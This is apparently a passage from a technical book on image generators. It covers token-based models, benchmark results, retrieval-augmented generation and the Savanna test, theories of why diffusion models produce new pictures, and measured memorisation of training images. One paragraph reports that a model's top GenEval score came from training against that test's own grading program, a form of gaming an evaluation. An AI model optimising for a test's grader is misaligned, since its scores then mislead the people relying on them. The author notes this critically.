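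To prepare the model for its own mistakes, Zhang and colleagues put mistakes into the training data. For 60 per cent of the tokens in each grid, they replaced the best codebook entry with a random choice from the closest ones, but still trained the model to predict the correct tokens. At first this made the pictures worse, because they were adding all the earlier grids together before giving them to the transformer, which made its input too complicated. The method worked only after they stopped doing this.

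Larger pictures brought another problem. When training moved from 256 to 512 pixels, the score on GenEval, the test of simple prompts, fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Each picture now had about 3,000 more tokens, nearly all of them in the finer grids, and the training penalty counted every token equally. The model therefore improved its detail at the expense of the layout. The researchers corrected this by weighting each token in a grid of height h and width w by

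1 / (h · w)^0.9

The weights made a 64-by-64 grid count only twice as much as a 2-by-2 grid, instead of 1,024 times as much, and the artefacts disappeared.

NextFlow's codebook also differs from DALL-E's. Its tokenizer chooses entries that match both how a patch looks and what it shows, using features from a network trained to relate images to text. An ordinary codebook restored pictures slightly more accurately, but a generator trained with NextFlow's codebook learned faster and followed prompts better. Autoencoders for diffusion models involve the same compromise.

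Zhang and colleagues offer an optional diffusion decoder. It improves small faces and lettering but can alter fine structures, which is a drawback when a user wants to edit one part of a picture and keep the rest. They left it off in their tests.

### What a language model adds

A language model can work out what a prompt implies before drawing begins. Without this step, a model asked for "China's national treasure" may draw a red panda, an example given by Zhang and colleagues. Asked for a maple leaf in summer, it may draw a red one, because so many photographs of maple leaves show them in autumn. The researchers trained NextFlow to write out its reasoning before drawing, using a million examples that each contained an instruction, a written chain of reasoning and a picture. Its score on WISE, a test of prompts that require general knowledge, rose from 0.60 to 0.70 out of 1. They compared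 the same intermediate version of the model with and without reasoning, so the gain is good evidence that this step helped.

Reasoning can improve some results and worsen others. Zhang and colleagues also list scores for BAGEL, an open hybrid, on a broader test called PRISM-Bench. With reasoning, its accuracy on named people and things rose from 54.6 to 61.2 out of 100, but its score for lettering fell from 37.4 to 31.7 and its score for long prompts fell from 61.7 to 58.0. Its overall score therefore barely changed, from 65.1 to 65.2.

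The *GenOlympiad* results showed that a separate language model can do much of the reasoning by rewriting the prompt. A shared sequence, though, gives the drawing part access to the whole conversation, including earlier pictures, instead of a rewritten summary.

Users can edit a picture in several steps because each request can draw on the earlier pictures. For example, a user can ask for a cat in a detective's hat, then for the same cat in a video game. Keeping whatever the user didn't ask to change the same is still difficult, and OpenAI presented more consistent results over several edits as one of the main improvements in Images 2.5.

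A language model also helps an image generator with written words, because it has already learned spelling and can compose the text for a poster. OpenAI says GPT-4o's image generation renders text accurately and handles 10 to 20 different objects in a prompt, compared with about five to eight for other systems, but it describes no test behind these numbers. A codebook can still distort the strokes of written characters, so GLM-Image has a separate encoder for them.

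### Token models measured against diffusion

Zhang and colleagues collected scores for many models on the same tests. DPG measures how well pictures follow long prompts, and the lettering scores come from PRISM-Bench. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Method | GenEval | DPG | WISE | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | Diffusion | 0.82 | 83.8 | 0.50 | 56.3 |
| Qwen-Image | Diffusion | 0.87 | 88.3 | 0.62 | 61.6 |
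| BAGEL | Hybrid | 0.88 | – | 0.52 | 37.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Tokens | 0.80 | 84.2 | 0.35 | 26.1 |
| Emu3.5 | Tokens | 0.86 | 88.3 | – | – |
| NextFlow | Tokens | 0.84 | 88.3 | 0.62 | 49.8 |
| GPT Image 1 | Partly undisclosed | 0.84 | 85.2 | 0.80 | – |

NextFlow matches Qwen-Image on long prompts and general knowledge with about a quarter of the weights, but its lettering is clearly worse. GPT Image 1 leads by a wide margin in general knowledge, which fits OpenAI's account of a generator built into a strong chat model. The GenEval column is less reliable because a language model rewrote the prompts for FLUX.1 dev, BAGEL, Emu3.5 and NextFlow, but not for Qwen-Image.

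Token models do better at editing. On ImgEdit, a test that a GPT model grades out of 5, NextFlow scored 4.49 and Emu3.5 scored 4.41, ahead of Qwen-Image at 4.27 and GPT Image 1 at 4.20. But the small hybrid by Chen and colleagues scored only 3.62, so the design alone does not guarantee a high score.

That hybrid scored 0.91 on GenEval, the highest in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. But this score deserves little weight, because they used GenEval's own grading program as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trained the model to do well on that test.

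Tencent instead had more than 100 professional evaluators compare pictures from HunyuanImage 3.0 and its rivals for 1,000 prompts, with one attempt per prompt. The model's net lead was 5.0 per cent over OpenAI's GPT-Image, 2.6 per cent over Google's Nano Banana and 1.2 per cent over ByteDance's Seedream 4.0. These margins are small, and Tencent ran the test itself. The same model finished last of four on the harder prompts that Abdoli and colleagues chose.

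Chen and colleagues found that most ways of combining an autoregressive model with diffusion performed about equally well, and concluded that the amount and quality of the training data set the upper limit on performance. They consider a design good enough if it is simple, scales easily and runs fast. They favour systems in which diffusion does most of the generation, because developers have found many ways to speed it up, and they note that GPT-4o took longer to produce a picture.

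## Generators that look up reference photographs

A generator's weights don't change after training, so it can't reliably draw a car that went on sale last week. It also can't reliably draw things that appeared in too few training images, such as rare dog breeds. Since 2022 developers have tackled both problems with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds photographs and then uses them as a guide for drawing. The first step is an ordinary image search, but the generator still computes the final picture from scratch.

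### How a photograph guides the drawing

*Re-Imagen* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google diffusion model that searches a database for the two images whose captions best match the words of the prompt. The first half of the denoiser, a U-Net, processes the noisy picture and each fetched image with its caption. The program sets the noise level to zero for the fetched images because they are clean. An attention layer then lets every region of the noisy picture draw on every region of the fetched images, and the second half of the network estimates the noise.

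The effect is easiest to see in a model where words and reference images share one attention calculation. In the earlier example, a region where a wheel was forming put a weight of 0.88 on the word "bicycle" and received a redness of 0.80. Now add a region from a photograph of a dull red bicycle, with the key (2, 0, 1, 0) and a redness of 0.5. Its product with the wheel's query is 6, and dividing by √4 gives 3. The photograph gets a weight of 0.71, and the weight on "bicycle" falls to 0.26. The wheel's redness drops to 0.59, much closer to the photograph's 0.5.

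The wheel region receives a weighted mixture of numbers that describe the photograph, and the program copies none of the photograph's pixels. The loop still starts from random noise and computes every value, so a different seed produces a different picture from the same photograph. When Chen and colleagues asked for a Braque Saint-Germain, a French dog breed, on grass, Re-Imagen drew the dog from a different angle than the one in the reference image.

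Token models can do the same with a longer sequence. *ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Emu3.5 to run its own text and image searches. The program converts the photographs it finds to image tokens and adds them to the sequence before the model draws. The model's drawings stay in the sequence too, so it can check a picture, search again and draw a corrected version.

A prompt and a photograph can pull in different directions. With ordinary guidance, one of the two often took over in Re-Imagen, so the researchers used two formulas:

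prediction = photographs only + w · (both − photographs only)

prediction = prompt only + w · (both − prompt only)

The first formula strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture, and the second strengthens the influence of the photographs. At each step the program picks one at random. Using each about half the time worked best. Using the second more often made the dog look more like the one in the photograph but weakened the match with the rest of the prompt.

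People rated Re-Imagen on 250 prompts about dog breeds, foods, landmarks, birds and animated characters, judging the best of four pictures for each. For dogs, 80 per cent of its pictures matched both the animal and the prompt, compared with 28 per cent for Imagen, the generator it was built on. For birds, which Imagen already drew well, the share rose only from 84 to 92 per cent. But the researchers supplied the right photographs for every prompt, so the test does not show how often a search would have found them.

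Retrieval-augmented diffusion, another 2022 method, also trained a model on images together with similar images. Users picked the reference images themselves, and the method was good at transferring artistic style.

### Look-ups in commercial generators

Commercial generators could search for facts before they could search for images. Google's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* announced in November 2025 that the model could use Google Search to retrieve data for a prompt. It could not look up images, but Nano Banana 2 can. Fortin and Alessio (2026) introduced the newer model on 26 February in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, with a demonstration app that uses web images and live weather data to draw the view from a window in a chosen place.

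The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* summarises Google's guide to the image search feature, which works best for particular places, such as churches and bridges, and for particular species of animals and plants. Google's examples include a church in the French town of Voiron and two species of butterfly. The feature does not work for people. At first only developers could use it, through Google's programming interface. Users can also supply up to 14 reference images of their own.

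OpenAI added web search to its image generator in April 2026, in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that this mode can make up to eight consistent images from one prompt, and that only paying users get its extended outputs. OpenAI describes the search results as live web data but doesn't specify whether the generator receives photographs or only facts. A safety model checks every image that goes into the generator and can stop generation.

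### Savanna, a test of things that have just appeared

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, tested whether look-ups work for things only days old. Their benchmark, Savanna, has 500 prompts based on news from July 2026 about entertainment, sports, fashion, products and culture. An automated pipeline wrote the prompts:

1. It ran 50 standing news queries, such as "race car livery unveiling", day by day, and collected each article with related reports. All later searches were limited to results published within three days of the article.
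2. A language model picked something recognisable from the text. In other cases, a vision-language model picked an object that appeared in the photographs but not in the text. This second method produced 101 of the 500 prompts.
3. The pipeline searched for eight images of the thing and kept it only if at least half of them showed something else. It also dropped anything for which the correct images did not agree on a single appearance.
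4. A model wrote a prompt that put the thing in a new scene without describing what it looked like.

For example, the pipeline rejected a T-shirt that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup, because only a quarter of the generated images were wrong. It then chose her face-shaped bag, for which three quarters were wrong. Three annotators with PhD-level training checked every prompt.

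The three-day limit is meant to recreate the web as it was just after the news broke. To check this, the researchers followed 50 new things as they came out. An ordinary search on the third day found a correct image for 76 per cent of them. A search on the seventh day, limited to results from the first three days, found one for 78 per cent, so the limit is a fair substitute for searching at the time.

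Savanna scores searching and drawing separately. The search score is the percentage of prompts for which the system found a usable picture of the right thing. The generation score is

100 × (0.8 × identity + 0.2 × context)

Identity is 1 if the picture shows the right thing, 0.2 if it is partly right and 0 if wrong. Context is the share of the other requirements that the picture meets. A vision-language model does the judging, and it agreed with people on 98 per cent of the search and identity judgements in a sample of 100 images.

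Most systems in the comparison run a search agent, a language model that can use search tools, before a separate image generator. SCOPE is a program that gives such tools to a general language model, here GPT-6 Astra.

| What does the searching | Generator | Search score | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in search | GPT-Image-2 | – | 26.4 |
| Built-in search | Nano Banana Pro | – | 26.1 |
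| Built-in search | Nano Banana 2 | – | 34.9 |
| Unify-Agent | Nano Banana Pro | 23.2 | 31.6 |
| Gen-Searcher | Nano Banana Pro | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra with SCOPE | Nano Banana Pro | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Ranger-8B | Qwen-Image-Edit | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Ranger-8B | Nano Banana Pro | 67.2 | 58.9 |

A picture with a perfect scene but the wrong object scores 20, so GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro usually drew the wrong object when they did their own searches. Nano Banana Pro's score more than doubled when it used references from Ranger-8B, the agent that Li and colleagues trained. The generator was the same in both cases, which is strong evidence that finding the right photograph was the main obstacle. With Ranger's references, even Qwen-Image-Edit, an open-weight model, nearly matched the best result any other agent achieved with Nano Banana Pro.

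Ranger-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro solve prompts that the test's pipeline had made from January-to-June news, then trained Ranger on the 15,119 attempts that ended with the right reference. The test uses news from other months, but Ranger was trained on this kind of prompt and the other models were not, so its lead is probably smaller on other kinds of prompts.

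### Why the searches failed

New things have few photographs online, and search engines may not have indexed them yet, so Ranger reads about them before looking for pictures. For a redesigned Zero Sugar drink bottle, it found in the official release that the bottle had a black cap and an updated label, and used those details in its image search. Ranger's first image search returned a correct image among the first four results for 71.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 66.0 per cent for GPT-5.1 searching directly from the prompt and 54.4 per cent for Qwen3-VL without Ranger's training.

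Search results also mix pictures of the new thing with pictures of things that look or sound like it, such as last season's football kit or an older film with the same title. Ranger checks each picture against the text it has read, the caption and the other candidates. On the prompts with the most misleading results, it found the right reference 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with SCOPE.

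Generators tend to reproduce whatever is in a reference photograph, so even a correct photograph can cause errors if it shows other things too. Ranger crops such photographs. Given the full photograph of Harlow's bag, Qwen-Image-Edit drew the face on it with heavy eyebrows and oversized features. Given the cropped version, it drew a flatter face with smaller eyes. Over 102 prompts, cropping raised the identity score by 6.3 points with Qwen-Image-Edit and 3.8 with Nano Banana Pro. These gains are much smaller than those from finding the right photograph.

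### An earlier agent, and better-known subjects

Gen-Searcher, which ranks third among the agents on Savanna, is also built on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, first trained it on about 10,000 examples of searches and then used reinforcement learning. Scoring only the finished pictures gave unreliable feedback because the open generator often drew badly even when the agent had found the right information, so they also scored the text the agent passed to the generator.

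Feng and colleagues built their own benchmark, KnowGen, from 630 prompts on subjects from astronomy to anime. Gen-Searcher raised Qwen-Image's score on it by about 16 points out of 100, but Nano Banana Pro's by only about 3. Nano Banana Pro already had its own text search, and it had also generated the pictures that KnowGen uses as correct answers, which probably favoured it.

Ranger's advantage nearly disappears on KnowGen. With Qwen-Image-Edit as the generator, Ranger scored 27.8 and Gen-Searcher 26.4, while Nano Banana Pro scored 50.4 without any outside agent. Many of KnowGen's subjects have been on the web for years, so an agent's ability to tell a new product from last year's matters less there.

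### Searching when the generator already knows

Looking things up can also make pictures worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, tested three policies on prompts modelled on requests to a commercial image platform. The scores below, out of 100, are for Qwen-Image-2:

| What the prompt needs | No search | Selective search | Search for every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
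| Nothing beyond what the generator knows | 70.7 | 76.5 | 60.4 |
| Pictures, such as a celebrity's face | 37.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| Facts, such as the dates in a timeline | 22.9 | 34.1 | 32.1 |

Searching for every gap lowered scores by about ten points on prompts the generator could already handle. The selective policy's gains come partly from having a second attempt, because its program made one picture with search results and one without, then kept the better of the two. The harm from needless searching is the more reliable finding, and it appeared in all three generators the researchers tested this way.

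Wang and colleagues describe two ways a found picture can do harm. In concept corruption, it overrides something the generator already drew correctly. In the copy effect, it has so much detail that the generator uses it as a template. Their agent searches only to fill important gaps, picks references with little unrelated content, and states in the prompt what to borrow from each, such as the colours of a robe.

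The best time to search also depends on the generator. The researchers trained a small FLUX.2 model on prompts enriched with search results, which taught it some of the missing subjects. They then retrained the search agent for the improved generator. Retraining the agent added 2.6 points with that generator but only 0.4 with the original one. But training can't remove the need for search. Of the 31,537 people, characters and other subjects that the researchers collected from user requests, 93.1 per cent appeared in only one prompt.

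GPT-Image-2 scored 71.0 on the prompts in this study that needed outside knowledge, compared with 26.4 on Savanna. Wang and colleagues also gave points for image quality and composition, while 80 per cent of the Savanna score is for drawing the right object. The subjects in Wang's study were also easier to find. The mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo, for example, had far more pictures online than a bag first photographed that week.

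### Credit and closeness to the source

A generator that looks up photographs can keep a record of its sources, which the weights of a trained model do not provide. Google's programming interface returns the title and web address of each source behind an answer, and the developer decides how to display them. It links passages of text to web pages, which suits a written answer better than a picture. The web address leads to the page where a photograph appeared, which may not name the photographer. Anyone who later sees the generated picture without the app's source list cannot tell which photographs guided it.

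Look-ups also make close copying easier. A generator's weights can hold only a tiny amount of data per training image on average, but the generator receives a reference photograph in far more detail when it draws. Copying raises a copyright issue, and the benchmarks do little to discourage it. Savanna checks whether a picture shows the right object in the requested scene, and its judge ignores differences in viewpoint and lighting. A picture that repeated the photographer's exact view of the bag in a new setting would therefore score as well as one that showed the bag from another side.

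## Why most generated images are new

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a fixed collection of pictures, and the best possible denoiser for that collection can only return the pictures in it. As the physicist Giulio Biroli put it in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." Yet diffusion models mostly produce pictures that are not in their training sets.

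### What a perfect denoiser would return

The one-pixel dataset of a black and a white picture had a formula for the best estimate, and the same formula extends to any collection. For training pictures y₁, y₂ and so on, the best estimate of the clean picture behind a noisy one, x_t, is a weighted average:

x̂₀ = Σᵢ wᵢ · yᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / (2(1−a))) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / (2(1−a)))

Here dᵢ is the distance between x_t and √a · yᵢ, so dᵢ² adds up the squared differences over all pixel values. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy picture came from training picture i. The ideal score, the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable, follows directly:

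score = (√a · x̂₀ − x_t) / (1−a)

For the black and white pixels, the weighted average reduces to the earlier tanh formula.

Each denoising step moves the picture towards this average, and so closer to the training picture with the largest weight, which raises that weight further. By the end, one weight is almost 1 and the others are almost 0. In large pictures this happens very early, because the distance adds up over every pixel value. If two photographs of 512 by 512 pixels differ by 0.5 in each value, the odds in favour of the right one are already about e⁹⁸ to 1 at a = 0.001, when the picture is almost pure noise.

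Token models have the same problem. If every training caption is different, a model gets the lowest possible penalty by giving all the probability to the one picture that came with each caption. Such a model would reproduce that picture token by token.

Every new picture therefore departs from the training goal. Most departures would produce static or blur, so researchers also have to explain why the results look like sensible pictures.

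### Patches from different pictures

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the best possible denoiser under two constraints of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the noisy picture shifts the result by the same amount, because the network uses the same weights everywhere.

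Under both limits, the formula keeps its form but works on patches. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of the same size from every position in every training picture. It then estimates the pixel by averaging those patches' centre pixels, giving more weight to patches that match better. Distant pixels can therefore end up matching patches from different pictures. Equivariance alone would give only shifted copies of training pictures, while locality alone would give mixtures in which every patch stays in its original position.

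Kamb and Ganguli proved that each pixel in the finished picture has the value of the centre pixel of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. If the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture, a perfect denoiser returns only those two pictures, but the patch formula with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can return any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. On a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, such stripes alone give about 4.9 million patterns.

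The researchers then tested the formula on real networks, a U-Net and a ResNet (a plain stack of convolutions), trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. They measured how large an area affected each pixel at each noise level and set the formula's patch size to match, adjusting nothing else. Then they gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures using r², which reaches 1 when the formula predicts the pixel values exactly. For the best network on each of the four collections, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. This is strong evidence for the formula because it predicts individual pictures, including ones far from any training picture.

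The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as some trousers with three legs and some tops with three arms. Patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels across late in the process, so by then the calculation for one trouser leg doesn't depend on how many others there are.

Most generators now use attention, which breaks the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unchanged formula with a U-Net that has attention layers, using 100 pictures from a model trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² fell to 0.77, well above the 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of pictures, the network drew a recognisable object, while the formula produced a less coherent mosaic with a similar layout. The researchers used small models because their theory covers only convolutional networks, and more complex image collections need attention and latents.

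### Two networks with no photographs in common

If a generated picture depended on particular training photographs, a network trained on different photographs should draw a different picture. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this with small pictures of celebrity faces in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They removed duplicates, split the collection into two sets with no pictures in common, and trained a U-Net on each. Then they started both networks from the same noise.

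When two networks were trained on separate sets of 100 or fewer face photographs, each returned near-copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000 in each set, the results resembled a training face but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks drew nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any in either set. Replacing every training photograph hardly changed the result, so the picture must depend on what the two sets had in common, such as the usual arrangement and shading of faces.

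The networks also have a built-in tendency to use certain patterns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the networks remove noise by keeping wave-like patterns that follow outlines and fill even areas, and by weakening the rest. The networks still partly used these patterns when trained on artificial pictures for which others would have worked better. This tendency suits photographs, which helps to explain why 100,000 examples were enough.

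According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026), diffusion models trained on the same kind of data often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise, even when their designs and training methods differ.

### New pictures come before copies

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed the same kind of network throughout its training. They trained a U-Net with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and checked how many were copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its closest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second closest.

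Picture quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying started later, after roughly 300 steps per training picture. By that rule, it begins after about 300,000 steps with 1,024 faces and after nearly 10 million with 32,768. In between, the network makes good pictures that are not copies, and this period grows in proportion to the number of training pictures.

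Larger sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even when the researchers used the whole set at every step so that every network had processed each of its pictures equally often. The delay therefore isn't just a result of each picture in a small set coming up more often during training.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. At low noise, the perfect denoiser's estimate jumps from one training picture to the next. In the one-pixel example at a = 0.99, the estimate goes from −0.76 to +0.76 as the noisy value moves from −0.01 to +0.01. Networks learn smooth functions first and sharp jumps much later. Adding training pictures gives the function more jumps but hardly changes the smooth version.

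At 300 steps per picture, the first Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million pictures, would start copying after 48 billion steps. This is only a rough indication of scale, because Stable Diffusion has over 200 times as many weights as this U-Net, and larger networks started copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues also used a simpler training method than most developers do. With the usual method, on artificial data, the same two stages appeared after far fewer steps.

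### Do the explanations fit together?

Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it comes from the training pictures rather than the convolutions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so a good denoiser relies mostly on nearby pixels whatever its design. The researchers showed that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, relies on nearby pixels in much the same way. The pattern was very different for specialised collections of pictures. If they are right, a transformer could also become partly local through training.

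Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the pictures nor locality is enough by itself. They trained versions of one U-Net on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started them all from the same noise:

| Version of the network | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, shrinks the grid three times | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Shrinks the grid four times | Mostly copies of training faces |
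| Shrinks the grid twice | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Treats opposite edges as joined | Faces with features out of place |

The training pictures were the same throughout, so the design made the difference. This seems to contradict the finding that different networks draw nearly the same picture, but the size of the training set may explain the conflict. With 1,000 faces, the networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained were still between copying and drawing new faces, and at that stage small changes in design could easily change the result.

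Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, group the explanations into limits on a network's capacity, effects of the training process, and preferences built into the design. They consider each plausible but say that how they interact is poorly understood. They regard it as largely settled that large models do not copy because developers stop training long before copying would begin. They consider it still unclear what a network learns before that point and why the results look good.

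Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 show why simply comparing network size with data size is not enough. They varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 pictures and the network from 3 million to 201 million weights. Adding pictures delayed copying and adding weights made it start earlier, but both improved quality. FID, the usual quality score, could not detect copying, because it was almost the same whether they compared the generated pictures with the training set or with unseen pictures, even after the network had started to copy.

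Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, give a reason to doubt that the matter is settled. They compared a network's intermediate estimates of the clean picture, made during generation, with training pictures and with unseen pictures of the same class. As models grew larger and trained longer, their estimates became relatively closer to the training pictures, but no less similar to the unseen ones. A model can therefore be biased towards its training pictures without copying any of them.

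Their simplified mathematical model also predicts that this bias grows when the condition is narrower, because fewer training pictures match it. In text-to-image generators, the bias may therefore be larger for detailed prompts, which may match very few captions.

### Larger models

There is less evidence from large text-to-image models, and it suggests that patches are only part of the explanation. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) argues that a denoiser that uses only nearby parts of the image to denoise each area can work early and late in generation but must fail during a short period in between.

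*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) looked for such a period in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and in DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that generates images of a requested class of object. The researchers kept the weights unchanged but restricted attention so that each patch could directly use information only from patches within a small radius. This restriction is weaker than true locality, because information can still spread from neighbour to neighbour through the layers.

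*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in both models, the period when distant information was needed closely matched the period when the picture's subject was decided. The paper gives the example of a zebra, where stripes in one corner of the picture make stripes in another corner more likely. Before the subject is settled, distant patches have to be coordinated so that one half does not become a zebra and the other a leopard. Afterwards, nearby patches are usually enough. In Stable Diffusion 3, adding a description of the subject reduced the effect of distant patches, so the prompt provides some of this coordination.

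*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025) assigns a similar role to attention. In theory, adding one attention layer to a convolutional network makes the separate patches consistent with one another across the picture. On a simple artificial dataset, generated images were far more consistent with attention than without it.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) also applies a patch theory to image tokens. It covers models that remove noise from tokens, where the noise replaces some of them at random. The theory weights each training patch by how many of its tokens differ from those in the noisy patch. It explains less when the training set is small and the codebook or the patches are large, because exact matches become rare and the formula goes back to copying whole pictures. It does not cover autoregressive models such as the first DALL-E.

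Kamb and Ganguli predicted individual pictures made by small networks, but none of these studies does so for a large text-to-image generator. Biroli called Kamb and Ganguli's result a very important part of the story but "not the whole story".

### Are generators collage machines?

Critics sometimes describe generators as collage machines that cut up photographs and paste the pieces together. The 2007 program that illustrated children's stories with clip art did work this way. For diffusion models, the best evidence for this description is Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory, in which every finished pixel comes from a training patch. They call the pictures from small convolutional networks "patch mosaics".

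In the theory, each of these patches supplies only its centre pixel, and the next pixel may come from a patch in another photograph, whereas a piece pasted into a collage brings its whole contents. The patches are also tiny by the end of the process, and a few pixels of plain sky or skin look much the same in thousands of photographs, so there is often no single source. In a picture only 32 pixels wide, though, five pixels can cover most of an eye, so a small picture could still take a recognisable feature from one photograph.

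The formula also needs access to the training pictures, while the trained network has only its weights, which are too small to hold most of those pictures. The network's output nearly matches what the formula produces by comparing with every patch, but this does not show that the network stores the patches.

The experiment with two separate sets of faces is even harder to explain as collage, because the two networks made the same picture, and two people cutting up different piles of magazines would not. Collage is a better description of what happens when a model has memorised a particular training image, which researchers have measured directly.

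### What "new" can mean

In the weakest sense, a picture is new if it is not a near-copy of a training picture. Marion and Wu call this novelty and separate it from fidelity, which measures how closely the pictures match the real distribution. Pictures can have one without the other, since pure static is perfectly novel and a perfect copy has high fidelity. The experiments on faces and CIFAR-10 suggest that diffusion models trained on enough varied pictures usually produce new ones in this sense.

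A picture can also be new because it combines familiar things in a way that no training picture did, like the green school buses that a generator drew in 2015. The patch theory explains combinations of small pieces, but a green bus combines a colour with a whole object. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) offers a theory closer to this case, treating data as a hierarchy in which small features form larger parts and these form a whole. It shows how a diffusion model can learn the parts and assemble them into new wholes. The number of examples needed grows far more slowly with the size of the data than if the model had to learn every whole separately. In practice, this ability has limits. For example, Stable Diffusion drew Neuschwanstein Castle but left out the coaster.

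In the strongest sense, a new picture is a new kind of picture, as the first Cubist paintings were. Training works against this, because it rewards a model for matching the distribution of existing pictures. Two networks that produce the same face after training on separate sets of photographs have learned what faces usually look like. Diffusion models sometimes produce pictures outside that distribution, but the examples in these studies, such as three-legged trousers, are errors. None of these studies attempted a direct test, which would train a generator only on art made before a movement began and check whether it ever produced anything like that movement. Benjamin Hoover, a machine-learning researcher at Georgia Tech and IBM, told Quanta Magazine that people also assemble things from what they have experienced. If so, a new kind of picture may differ from a new combination only in degree.

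## When a generator reproduces a training image

When given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the first version of Stable Diffusion produced an almost exact copy of the photograph on the American evangelist's Wikipedia page. Researchers call this memorisation. Generators don't usually do this, but it happens often enough to measure, and the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a copy.

### What counts as a copy

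A copy rarely matches its original in every pixel, so Nasr and colleagues measured the distance between two pictures a and b as

√( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and d is the number of values. They counted a training image as memorised if somebody without the image could get the model to produce a picture within 0.15 of it. That allows a typical error of 38 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but the clearest copies were much closer. The Lotz picture was 0.031 away from the original, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG already moves it by about 0.02.

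Under this definition, a recognisable new portrait of a public figure is not a copy. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly him, but even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. The model had learned what many photographs of Obama have in common, and no single photograph supplied the pose, light and background. Nasr and colleagues point out that such a portrait can still harm somebody's privacy.

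Pixel distance can also mislead. A small picture of a plain blue sky is very close to many others without being a copy of any, so for small pictures the researchers asked whether the nearest training image was unusually near compared with the 50 nearest. Pixel distance also misses a copied sofa in an otherwise new room. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a broader definition that covers any picture with an object or background that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes. To find such pictures, they used networks that compute embeddings for detecting copies.

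### Searching 175 million pictures

To look where copies were most likely, Nasr and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to find the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set. They then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite their different seeds, a program flagged them as a probable copy. The program compared pictures tile by tile, since many seemed similar only because they had the same grey background.

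The search found 94 training images by the distance rule, and 109 when the researchers included near-copies they identified by eye. Of these, 58 per cent were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters.

The search found about one copy for every 3,200 captions. Ordinary prompts would probably produce far fewer, because the researchers chose the most duplicated images. But the 109 copies it found are a minimum for the whole model, since the search left out nearly all of the 160 million training images and any copy that appeared in fewer than ten of 500 attempts.

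The same search on Google's Imagen recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. This rate, 2.3 per cent, is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list of duplicates. In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers tried to recover the training images least like any others. Imagen reproduced three of 500, each of which occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. A generator can therefore memorise an image that has no duplicates, though this seems to be rare.

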